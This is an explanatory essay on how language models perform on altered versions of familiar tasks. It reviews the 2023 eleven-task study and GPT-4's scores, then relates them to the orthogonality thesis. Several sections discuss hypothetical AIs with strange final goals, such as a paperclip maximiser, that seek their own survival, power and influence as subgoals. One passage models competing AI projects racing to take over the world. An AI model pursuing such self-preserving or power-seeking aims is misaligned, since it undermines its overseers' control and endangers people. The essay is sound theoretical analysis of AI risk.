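# How well language models perform on altered and unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks

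## What it means to change a familiar task

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of human writing. People now use these models for arithmetic, programming, planning and many other tasks, and researchers want to know how general the models' skills are. One way to test this is to change a condition of a task but not the method of solving it. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9.

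Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we start with the right column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so we write another 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. We can check this in decimal, where the base-9 numeral 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is written 100 in base 9. Anyone who can add in columns already knows the procedure and only needs to remember to carry at nine. Someone who answers 89 has added in base 10, and the answer can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9.

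The example comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on eleven tasks and on altered versions of them. It found that the leading models of early 2023 did consistently worse on the altered versions.

### Why some versions of a task are far more common

A language model is first trained to predict text. A neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the one that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

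Further training then turns the network into a usable product. Developers may show it chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards some and penalises others. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers or on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and programming.

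Much of the recent progress has come from letting models work for longer before they answer. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes on the way to its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work at length this way. This matters especially for altered tasks. If a model answers 27 + 62 at once, it may be reproducing a sum that appeared many times in its training text, which doesn't help in base 9. Writing out the carrying lets it apply the new rule column by column. In 2023, Wu and colleagues could only prompt for such steps by adding "Let's think step by step". Models trained to reason came later, which is one reason figures from 2023 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

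Language models favour base 10 because of the text they are trained on, not because of next-word prediction itself. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, points out that people write numbers in base 10, so the training text contains many base-10 sums and very few in base 9. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Shifting by 13 is no harder than shifting by 12, but it is over 100 times more common in Internet text. Similarly, the formula "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while "multiply by 7/5 and add 31" has no such use.

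McCoy and colleagues based their analysis on next-word prediction alone because this phase of training was much longer than the tuning that followed. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less so now, because reinforcement learning with checked answers need not use anything a person wrote. A program that checks base-9 sums is about as easy to write as one that checks base-10 sums, and a developer could generate millions of such sums. Outsiders can estimate how often a task appears on the web, but they know much less about what a company trained its models on afterwards.

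### A new input and a new set of conditions

Wu and colleagues put the idea into a compact notation. They treat a task as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, under a set of conditions *w* (they call *w* a "world model"):

*y* = *f*_w(*x*)

Here *f* is addition, *x* is the pair 27 and 62, and *w* includes the number base. So *f*_base 10(27, 62) = 89 and *f*_base 9(27, 62) = 100. For any task, *w*_default is the conditions that apply in most written examples of the task. The default task is *f* under *w*_default. A counterfactual variant is *f* under some other *w* that does not change the general method for solving the task.

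Ordinary tests hold the task's conditions *w* fixed, such as the number base in addition, and supply a new input *x*. This can be a weak test of a language model. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so the training text may well contain nearly every such sum with its answer, and a model could score perfectly by recall. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data "data contamination", and they can seldom rule it out for models trained on a large part of the web. Changing *w* makes recall less useful. Memorised base-10 sums would not be enough to add correctly in base 9, but a model that had learned a general procedure for adding could use it with one adjustment.

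The change to the task must also change the answer. 21 + 13 is 34 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column carries, so a model could get it right while ignoring the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore tested other bases using only sums whose answers differ from those in base 10.

Such a test measures the default-counterfactual gap, which is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the counterfactual variant, in percentage points. A model that gets 90% of base-10 sums right and 60% of base-9 sums right has a gap of 30 points. If the two versions are equally hard, a large gap is evidence that the skill depends on the default conditions. But one can always argue that the variant was a little harder, since base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. A small gap doesn't prove that the skill is general either,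 because the model may have seen examples of the variant in training.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the changed condition. Wu and colleagues guarded against this with a comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer depends on the same condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19.

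Calling a condition the "default" is a judgement about what is usual in text, and sometimes a debatable one. For a task about the positions of objects in a room, Wu and colleagues chose a vertical axis that points down as the default because most image-processing software draws that way, though several popular plotting libraries point it up. A "counterfactual" variant only has to depart from the usual conditions. It can be something people already know of, such as base 9, and the researchers did not try to guarantee that their variants were absent from the training data.

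### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

A second body of work, on cause and effect, also uses the term "counterfactual". The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a counterfactual question as one about whether an observed outcome would have been different if someone had acted differently. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. It follows the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the standard method is to infer the background circumstances from what actually happened, change the one action, and work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed.

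In these questions, one event changes and the world otherwise works as usual. Base-9 addition instead changes the condition under which the model must work out an answer, without changing any event, and the answer is as definite as it is in base 10.

Several benchmarks test the causal sense, including CRASS, IfQA, CounterBench and WhatIfBench. WhatIfBench, introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), contains 220 open questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another language model grades each free-form answer, half on whether its causal links hold together and half on how well it meets criteria specific to the question. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. This score isn't evidence of a default-counterfactual gap, because the benchmark has no default version of its questions for comparison.

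### Changed wording, changed rules, changed objectives

Researchers have altered familiar tasks in several ways, which test quite different things. The mildest is to change the wording, giving a problem new names or symbols but keeping its structure. A standard example uses Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about picking up and stacking blocks. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a "mystery" version in which the four actions have names such as "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". The renaming removes only the hints that the ordinary words gave, so every solution to the original puzzle still works once the names are swapped.

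Even mild changes to a task can lower accuracy. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 planning tasks, then the same tasks with every name replaced by a random string. GPT-5 went from 205 solved to 152, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 to 231, a drop of about 4. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote ordinary sums in the digits of 20 other scripts, such as Bengali and Thai, and accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average across four large models. The models could mostly read the digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly converted 92% of the numbers into ordinary numerals when that was the whole task. Accuracy improved most when Reddy and colleagues put a table of matching digits in the prompt. So a model can have the knowledge it needs to solve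 a reworded problem and still not apply it unprompted.

A changed rule alters how the task's world works, as in base-9 addition or chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. The line between rules and wording is not always sharp, because some changed rules allow a detour through the default task. The decimal check of 27 + 62 above took such a detour by translating into base 10, adding, and translating back. Wu and colleagues nonetheless put number bases among the deeper changes, as opposed to those that a simple substitution undoes. They also put a version of the programming language Python in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0 in the deeper group. Subtracting one from every index does not recover normal Python, because it breaks dictionary lookups, where the thing in brackets is a label and not a position.

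Changing a task's objective alters what counts as success but keeps the rules the same. Games give the clearest examples. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), researchers built 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, including some in which the first player to complete a row loses. Mathematicians call this misère play. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026), a paper on take-away games with strings of letters, defines it as keeping the same legal moves and changing only the winning condition.

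Changing a game's objective can change the best move. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player wants to leave the opponent with a multiple of three, because whatever the opponent takes, the player can restore a multiple of three, down to zero. From five counters, the right move is to take two. If whoever takes the last counter loses instead, a player wants to leave one, four or seven counters, so the right move from five is to take one. The two versions have the same position, legal moves and method of finding the answer, which is to look ahead from each move to the end of the game, but the answers differ. A changed objective therefore fits the notation as one more thing that *w* can contain.

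Most studies change a task's rules rather than its objective. Wu and colleagues altered features such as number bases, list positions, word order, compass directions and guitar tunings. Their version of the card game SET, in which they redefined a valid set of three cards, comes closest to changing the objective. Work on games often groups rule changes and goal changes together. For example, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) separates superficial variations from changes to goals or core mechanics. That division is sensible for measuring adaptability in general, but less useful for a question in the debate on AI risk that is specifically about goals.

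Models learn mostly from the writing of people who pursue human goals, such as winning a game, curing a patient or making money. They may pursue a goal that almost nobody has written about just as competently, or their performance may drop, as it did on addition in 2023 when the base changed from 10 to 9.

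## From altered tasks to unusual goals: the argument

This question bears on an older claim in the debate on AI risk, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the name from the mathematical word for perpendicular. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph. One such agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Another, the best-known example in this debate, is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

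Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are reasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan skillfully to move all his suffering to a Tuesday. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

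The thesis counters the hope that a clever enough AI would work out what is right and do it. Bostrom pairs it with a second claim, that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. An AI with a strange goal could then be dangerous if it were capable enough. Altered tasks are relevant because the danger depends partly on how well the AI pursues that goal. If a model's skill drops when the goal is unusual, a model that acquired a strange goal would be less capable than its performance on ordinary work suggests.

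### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's claim is about what is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal may not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, also describes a stronger form of the thesis, under which an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

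The strong form doesn't imply that an agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if aliens offered us a million dollars for each paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same factual questions about which actions lead to how many paperclips. So, on the strong form, it could be at least as good at making them as we would be if someone paid us. This would be false if, for example, an agent could only go on wanting paperclips by failing to notice how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it worse at everything else.

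Even the strong form only requires that some suitable agent exist among all possible designs. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Rebuilding AIXI-tl to want diamonds in the outside world would be hard, but this is consistent with the thesis.

Both forms of the thesis could be true even if the language models that developers train were worse at pursuing strange goals than ordinary ones, because some other design might do better. Experiments on altered tasks give direct evidence about these models but only indirect evidence about the thesis.

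The experiments also don't test models that have unusual goals of their own. A researcher who tells a model to add in base 9, or to lose a game on purpose, is like the aliens offering a million dollars, because the model pursues the objective at someone else's request. A model that does badly when told to lose would presumably do just as badly if losing were its own goal, so a poor result wouldn't show a difference between having a goal and being paid to pursue it. The experiments can show whether a model does worse on an unusual objective than the objective's own difficulty explains.

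### The argument in five steps

The argument from altered tasks to unusual goals runs as follows:

1. If a model's competence served all objectives equally well, a change to a task that keeps the method of solution should cost it little accuracy.
2. Such changes cost models a lot of accuracy.
3. So a model's competence depends partly on how familiar the task is.
4. What holds for changed rules also holds for changed objectives.
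5. So a model pursues unusual goals less efficiently than familiar ones.

Step 1 assumes that two tasks with the same method are about equally hard, which is often untrue. To multiply 27 by ten in base 10, you put a zero on the end and get 270. In base 9, putting a zero on the end multiplies by nine. Ten is written as 11, so you have to work out 27 × 11, which is 307. Long multiplication works in both bases, but only base 10 has a shortcut for this problem. A fair test would compare the drop in accuracy with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on familiarity, such as the number of elementary operations a simple program needs for each version.

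The argument also moves from premises about accuracy to a conclusion about efficiency. Given enough time, a reasoning model might get every sum right in both base 10 and base 9 but write three times as much in base 9. Its default-counterfactual gap would be zero despite the extra effort. Conversely, a large gap might shrink with little extra effort, after a single hint such as the table of matching digits that Reddy and colleagues put in the prompt.

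Step 2 is a finding about the leading models of early 2023 on the tasks of Wu and colleagues, and it may not be true of later models. In the planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, new names hurt performance much less for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for GPT-5, an earlier model. If gaps like these keep closing, the argument will lose its evidence even if its logic is sound.

### Why competence might stick to familiar tasks

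The strongest case for step 3 rests on how agents are built rather than on test scores. Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) starts from an idealised agent with three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that scores the predictions, and a planner that picks the plan with the best score. This agent's goal is easy to change because a new reward function can work with the same world model and planner.

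Planning from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation, so the developers of many working systems instead train a network to go straight from a situation to an action. Millidge calls this amortisation, since the computation used in training is spread over many later decisions that each need little computation. The drawback is that the old goal shapes everything the network has learned. A policy (a learned way of choosing actions) that does well under one reward function may do very badly under another. A network that learns only from reward may also fail to learn facts that didn't affect the reward, and so lack them when the goal changes.

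In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge illustrates the difference with chess. A program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power. A program that maps positions directly to moves has to see millions of games first, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well the network generalises. Writing out the carrying in a base-9 sum is quite like the first approach, and answering at once is quite like the second. Millidge also describes chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of planning. If that is right, the gaps between familiar and altered tasks should shrink as models do more of their reasoning in writing, and step 3 would apply mostly to quick answers.

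Millidge also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because most conceivable problems have no structure, whereas real-world goals share the same physics, the same arithmetic and much of the same economy. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much a system must give up to be good at many *realistic* goals. For Millidge, the important open question is how steeply that sacrifice grows as systems become more capable. The default-counterfactual gap is one rough way to measure it.

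A network that practised only making paperclips could amortise that skill just as another network amortises chess, so strange goals are not inherently harder to pursue. The extra difficulty comes from being ready for many goals or switching between them. Millidge's argument is about an agent that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, and he treats whether someone could design an agent for any given goal as a separate question. A language model would make such a switch if it learned its skills from human writing and later acquired a goal foreign to that writing. The argument from altered tasks is therefore much stronger for goals that appear late in training than for goals that a model has practised all along.

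If models most easily take on goals close to their training, that isn't necessarily good news. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that a chatbot would then take easily to friendly conversation, but an agent trained on long strategic games would take just as easily to seeking power.

### From rules to objectives

Step 4 needs the most additional evidence, because most of the experiments changed rules rather than objectives. There are still reasons to expect it to hold. A network may not store its objective separately from its knowledge. If Millidge is right about amortised policies, changing the objective could even harm performance more than changing the rules, because the objective has shaped all of the network's learned behaviour.

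But there is good reason to expect the opposite, because an agent can keep all its factual knowledge when its goal changes. A player who sets out to lose at chess still knows how the knight moves and can still foresee what the opponent will do with a free queen, whereas a changed rule makes some of that knowledge wrong. Arbital makes the point more generally, using the philosopher David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a question about what is, and it has the same answer for an agent that loves paperclips and one that hates them.

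Systems that mix planning with learned habits fall somewhere in between. AlphaGo, the Go program, searched through possible moves and used a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position was. If both players now try to lose, the search can look for losing moves immediately, but the estimates still come from games in which both sides tried to win. Reversing the estimates doesn't fix them, because the opponent is also playing differently.

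Language models have an advantage over Go programs here because people often write about goals they don't share, such as those of fictional villains, saboteurs, rival firms, and children who lose on purpose to a younger sibling. Another comment under Millidge's essay suggests that models trained on broad text can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, and that some of this flexibility probably survives reinforcement learning. If so, changing the objective could reduce a language model's performance less than switching to base 9 does, at least when a human might plausibly have the new goal. Neither line of reasoning is strong enough to replace direct tests, such as games in which only the goal changes.

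### Familiar work for an unfamiliar goal

Even if steps 1 to 4 hold, step 5 may not follow, because pursuing an unusual final goal may involve almost entirely familiar work. Paperclips are a very odd thing to want above all else, but making them is an ordinary business, and people have written at length about wire, factories, shipping and accounts.

The fullest statement of this reply is Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, which follows a paperclip maximiser down a chain of subgoals. To make paperclips on a cosmic scale, the agent needs matter, so it has to explore space, and for that it has to build probes. To build a probe, it has to gather the materials in one place, so it lays rails for a cart of titanium. The last subgoal in the chain is to move a controller upwards. Each subgoal comes with the condition that it mustn't wreck the ones above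 it. But whoever lays the rails can mostly ignore what the titanium is for, and an agent that wanted to hoard matter instead of turning it into paperclips would need the same rails.

Some goals do affect every subtask. The Arbital article's example is a flourishing future, which might require an agent to check throughout its work that none of its own computations is conscious. The article uses a hypothetical figure of 5% for the added computation and argues that a competent agent would simply do the extra work. The argument from altered tasks is only about a goal's familiarity, which is separate from how complicated the goal is or how much computation it requires. Human welfare is a very complicated goal even though it is a very common subject in text, and counting paperclips is simple despite being almost unheard of as a final goal.

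The effort a project takes can depend heavily on its mix of familiar and unfamiliar subtasks. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a project has 100 subtasks, and that a familiar one takes 1 unit of effort and an unfamiliar one takes 20. If 95% of the subtasks are familiar, the project takes 95 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 195 units. If only half are familiar, it takes 50 × 1 + 50 × 20 = 1,050. In general, if a share *f* of the subtasks is familiar and an unfamiliar one takes *k* times as much effort as a familiar one, the project takes 1 + (1 − *f*)(*k* − 1) times as much effort as a project of the same number of subtasks, all familiar.

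| Familiar subtasks (of 100) | Total cost if an unfamiliar one costs 20 | Total cost if an unfamiliar one costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 119 | 101 |
| 95 | 195 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,050 | 150 |

Experiments on altered tasks provide evidence about *k* but almost none about *f*, which might be very close to 1 for a goal like paperclips.

A strange goal should probably be compared with an ordinary goal that also involves unfamiliar work, rather than with a project made up entirely of familiar tasks. Nobody has built an interstellar probe, so an AI that wanted to spread human civilisation through the galaxy would face unfamiliar work, as would a paperclip maximiser operating at that scale. Suppose each goal has 100 subtasks, of which 30 are unfamiliar for the ordinary goal and 35 for the strange one. If a familiar subtask takes 1 unit and an unfamiliar one takes 20, the totals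 are 670 and 765, so the strange goal takes only 14% more.

The example understates the difficulty of unusual goals in one respect, because it counts effort but ignores failure. Suppose that familiar subtasks always succeed, unfamiliar ones succeed 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the project. The project then succeeds about 59% of the time with five unfamiliar subtasks and about 0.5% of the time with fifty. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again would do much better. The example also overstates the difficulty, because it assumes the agent doesn't learn. If the fifty unfamiliar subtasks are all of one kind, and the agent masters that kind after ten attempts, the total effort falls from 1,050 to 290.

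### What a cost would do to the thesis

Bostrom's thesis survives even if AIs with unusual goals turn out to cost more. As one of the replies to Millidge points out, a paperclip maximiser that is twice as expensive to run is still a possible agent. The thesis was meant to show that AI minds need not resemble human ones, in which intelligence and decency might happen to go together, and a single possible exception is enough to show that. This seems right, and it means that no experiment on altered tasks could refute the thesis in its original form. It also means that we can infer very little from the thesis about what developers are likely to build. A sceptic in the comments under the Arbital article complained that people defend a "true-but-useless" version and then rely on a more useful but less plausible one.

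The strong form is more vulnerable to counterevidence, though it isn't obvious how large a loss of efficiency would refute it. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this in the same comments. Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, which requires the efficiency to approach 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was too high even if it required only 50% efficiency. He also expected that, if orthogonality failed, it was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would be bad news.

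Needing extra effort matters most when agents compete. Christiano offered a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. If productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. If we put the invented totals from above into this model, an agent that needs 195 units of effort beats a rival that needs 100 about a quarter of the time, and one that needs 1,050 wins less than 1% of the time. So a strange goal could be a nuisance to an AI if *f* is 95% and a crippling weakness if *f* is 50%.

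Competition is also the main theme of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace on the forum LessWrong. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce such a maximiser. It would have to keep the idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and fight off rivals that value intelligence and influence directly. Lumpenspace expects these rivals to win over time.

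The natural reply is again that a maximiser can seek intelligence and influence as subgoals, because they help it make paperclips. Lumpenspace accepts this but thinks it leaves open which motives would last through a long contest. A commenter objects that selection doesn't always favour the clever, and gives ants as an example. Lumpenspace also concedes that a single AI with a crude goal might win early and end the contest. The altered tasks can't settle this dispute, because the handicap lumpenspace describes applies to any fixed goal, including human welfare, however often that goal appears in text.

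In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Nate Showell proposes picking a specific goal and asking whether developers could realistically build a general intelligence that has it. This is closer to something researchers can test than imagining a finished general intelligence and asking what it might want. Showell thinks the evidence so far suggests that developers couldn't build one with a narrow goal, because systems with narrow goals have stayed narrow. Protein-folding models only predict how proteins fold, and chess engines only play chess.

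Showell's question is a good one, but chess engines are weak evidence for answering it. They had narrow training data as well as a narrow goal, and either could explain why they stayed narrow. Evidence from language models suggests that the data matters more. Predicting the next word is about as narrow an objective as winning at chess, yet it produced much broader skills, as Showell partly acknowledges, because the text was about nearly everything. A developer who wants a capable system with a narrow goal can also now start with a broadly competent model and train it towards that goal. A better test is therefore to change the objective of a broadly competent model and measure how much of its competence it keeps.

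## The 2023 comparison of eleven tasks and their altered versions

Step 2 of the argument, that changing a task greatly reduces models' accuracy, rests mainly on a study that Wu and colleagues put online in 2023 and published in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, because Google had not released the largest. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores below are out of date, but later tests of this kind raise the same difficulties of interpretation.

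The researchers gave the models each task twice, once with a plain question and once with a request to think step by step. For writing programs, they used only the plain question. The prompts always stated the changed condition, so the models never had to discover it. For base 9, the prompts listed the digits 0 to 8, and for an altered programming language, they gave a full paragraph of rules and several examples.

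The companies had not disclosed what they trained these models on, so the researchers could not count how often a condition appeared in the training text. They also tried some open models, but these followed instructions so poorly that many of their answers were unusable.

### What changed in each task

In the arithmetic task, the models added 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Bases 11 and 16 use letters for the extra digits, starting with A for ten.

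Two tasks used an altered Python, called ThonPy, that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. If a program sorts the words "ab" and "ba" by the character at position 1, Python uses the second character and puts "ba" first, while ThonPy uses the first character and puts "ab" first. In one task the models had to work out what a program would print, and in the other they had to write a program from a description. Both drew on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems.

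Two more tasks were about language. In the first, the models had to find the main verb of a sentence and its subject. English normally puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object, and the researchers rearranged 100 sentences into the five other possible orders. With the verb first and the subject last, "They think LMs are the best" becomes "Think are the best LMs they". In the second, the models judged whether, given some premises, a conclusion was necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. One of the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems to contradict common sense. For example, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, it is necessarily true that all corgis are plants.

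Two tasks tested spatial reasoning. In the first, the prompt described a room with three objects on different sides, gave coordinates for north, south, east and west, and asked for the layout. The altered versions swapped two opposite directions, rotated all four, or shuffled them. In the second, the models wrote code to draw 100 things, such as a house or a penguin, either upright, flipped upside down, or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers banned built-in rotation commands so that a model could not draw the upright picture and then turn it with one line of code. They then turned the drawings back upright, and four people judged whether each one matched its object.

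In one music task, the models had to give the finger positions for a chord on a guitar or ukulele, first with the standard tuning and then with one or two strings tuned to different notes. In the other, they had to name one of the first seven notes of a famous tune, such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in C major or in one of 20 other keys.

The last two tasks were games. In chess, the models judged whether a four-move opening was legal, either from the usual starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. Half the openings were legal, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. SET is a card game in which each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if each of these attributes is either the same on all three or different on all three. The models saw twelve cards and had to name the one that completed a set with two given cards. In the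 altered game, exactly two of the three cards had to share a number, and the other attributes followed the usual rule.

### What GPT-4 scored

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, using the step-by-step prompt for every task except writing programs. For tasks with several variants, it shows one. The last column gives the score on the comprehension check for that variant.

| Task | Default | Altered condition | Altered | Gap (points) | Check |
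|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98.2 | Base 9 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | 73.5 | Positions count from 1 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | 82.5 | Positions count from 1 | 40.5 | 42.0 | none |
| Finding verb and subject | 76.0 | Verb, object, subject | 70.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 98.8 | False premises | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects in a room | 98.0 | Directions rotated 180° | 9.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
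| Drawing | 86.0 | Upside down | 51.0 | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Guitar chords | 42.5 | Two strings retuned | 10.0 | 32.5 | 100.0 |
| Notes of a melody | 64.3 | Keys other than C major | 44.9 | 19.4 | 94.3 |
| Legal chess openings | 87.8 | Knights and bishops swapped | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100.0 |
| SET | 100.0 | Changed rule for number | 61.0 | 39.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every variant of every task than on the default version, with either prompt. The other models mostly did too, but Claude 1.3, with the plain prompt, found the verb and subject in 55% of ordinary English sentences and in 56 to 65% of the rearranged ones. Some other comparisons are uninformative because the model could hardly do the default task. For example, PaLM-2 was no better than chance at ordinary chess openings, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose when the pieces were swapped.

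The size of a gap also depends on which problems the researchers included. Many short programs never refer to a position in a list, so they work equally well in Python and ThonPy. The 42-point gap for writing programs comes from the 53 problems where the difference between the two languages matters. On all 164 problems, GPT-4 scored 87.4% in Python and 68.2% in ThonPy, a gap of 19 points.

The choice of logic problems probably widened that gap too. Wu and colleagues picked problems whose premises GPT-4 considered true, and whose conclusions it judged true or false in agreement with the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore get the default version right from common sense, without doing any logic, but it couldn't rely on common sense when the premises were false. This was a sensible way to test how much the model relied on common sense, but it means that 98.8% isn't a clean measure of its skill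 at deduction.

Most of the other gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score of 70% up or down by about 9 points. That could explain the 6-point gap in the word-order task, but not gaps of 30 points or more.

### Understanding a change without applying it

The comprehension check matters because a model might fail an altered task simply by misunderstanding the changed condition. If it understood the condition and still failed, the failure is good evidence that its skill is tied to the default task.

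For each number base, the check had 200 questions about which number follows a given one. Half of the given numbers ended in the highest digit of the base, so that finding the next number required a carry. The other half ended in 0 and required no carry, so a model that always carried would do no better than one that never did. In base 9, GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly but got only 38.6% of the sums right. If it had made mistakes at the same 10% rate in each column of a sum, it would have got both columns right about 81% of the time. Misunderstanding the base therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

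The room task gives an even clearer example. GPT-4 had to write down the new coordinates of the four directions in the same answer as the layout. When the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, it wrote the coordinates correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms. It got 6 right with the plain prompt, and random placement would have gotten about 17. Scores below chance suggest that the model was following a wrong rule, most likely the familiar one, rather than just being confused.

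Something similar happened with the drawings. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a line at the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom if the picture is upside down. GPT-4 moved the line correctly in 99% of cases but often left the house or penguin upright. Other objects, such as cakes and unicorns, came out simpler or harder to recognise.

The researchers also separated objects that have a usual way up, such as a house, from those that don't. When the picture had to be turned by 90 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 21.3% for objects with a usual way up, but only from 76.2% to 69.8% for the others. So its main problem in this variant was turning the object rather than drawing it.

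The check is less helpful for the weaker models, which often failed it. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the output of very simple lines of code 94.1% of the time in Python but only 25.9% of the time in ThonPy. Its score of 10.6% on full ThonPy programs therefore doesn't show whether it could have applied the new rule if it had understood it. Wu and colleagues argue that passing a check under the default condition and failing it under another is also a sign of dependence on the default. Their argument is reasonable, but it describes a different weakness from the one the main test was meant to measure. They also concede that the ThonPy check doesn't measure comprehension alone, since a model has to work out what a little code does to pass it.

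### Common conditions and nearby ones

The best evidence that the altered tasks were not simply harder comes from comparing the number bases. Base 16 has six more digits than base 10 and a much larger addition table, whereas base 11 has only one more digit. If only difficulty mattered, we would expect models to do better in base 11 than in base 16. But programmers regularly use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses bases 9 and 11.

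With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. The other three models were much worse overall, but each also did better in both common bases than in either rare one. This pattern is hard to explain without familiarity, and it is the study's strongest support for step 3 of the argument, that competence depends partly on how familiar a task is.

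Swapping north and south hurt GPT-4 much less than swapping east and west. With the step-by-step prompt, it got 71% of the rooms right after the north-south swap and 23% after the east-west swap. In the default version the vertical axis pointed down, so swapping north and south made it point up, as on an ordinary graph. PaLM-2 did better with the north-south swap than without it, at 95% compared with 84%.

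The guitar task provides weaker evidence. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a common tuning that lowers the lowest string from E to D. It scored 25.8% with drop-D and 24.2% when another string went up from A to B, which is a much less common change. With 120 chords per tuning, this difference means very little.

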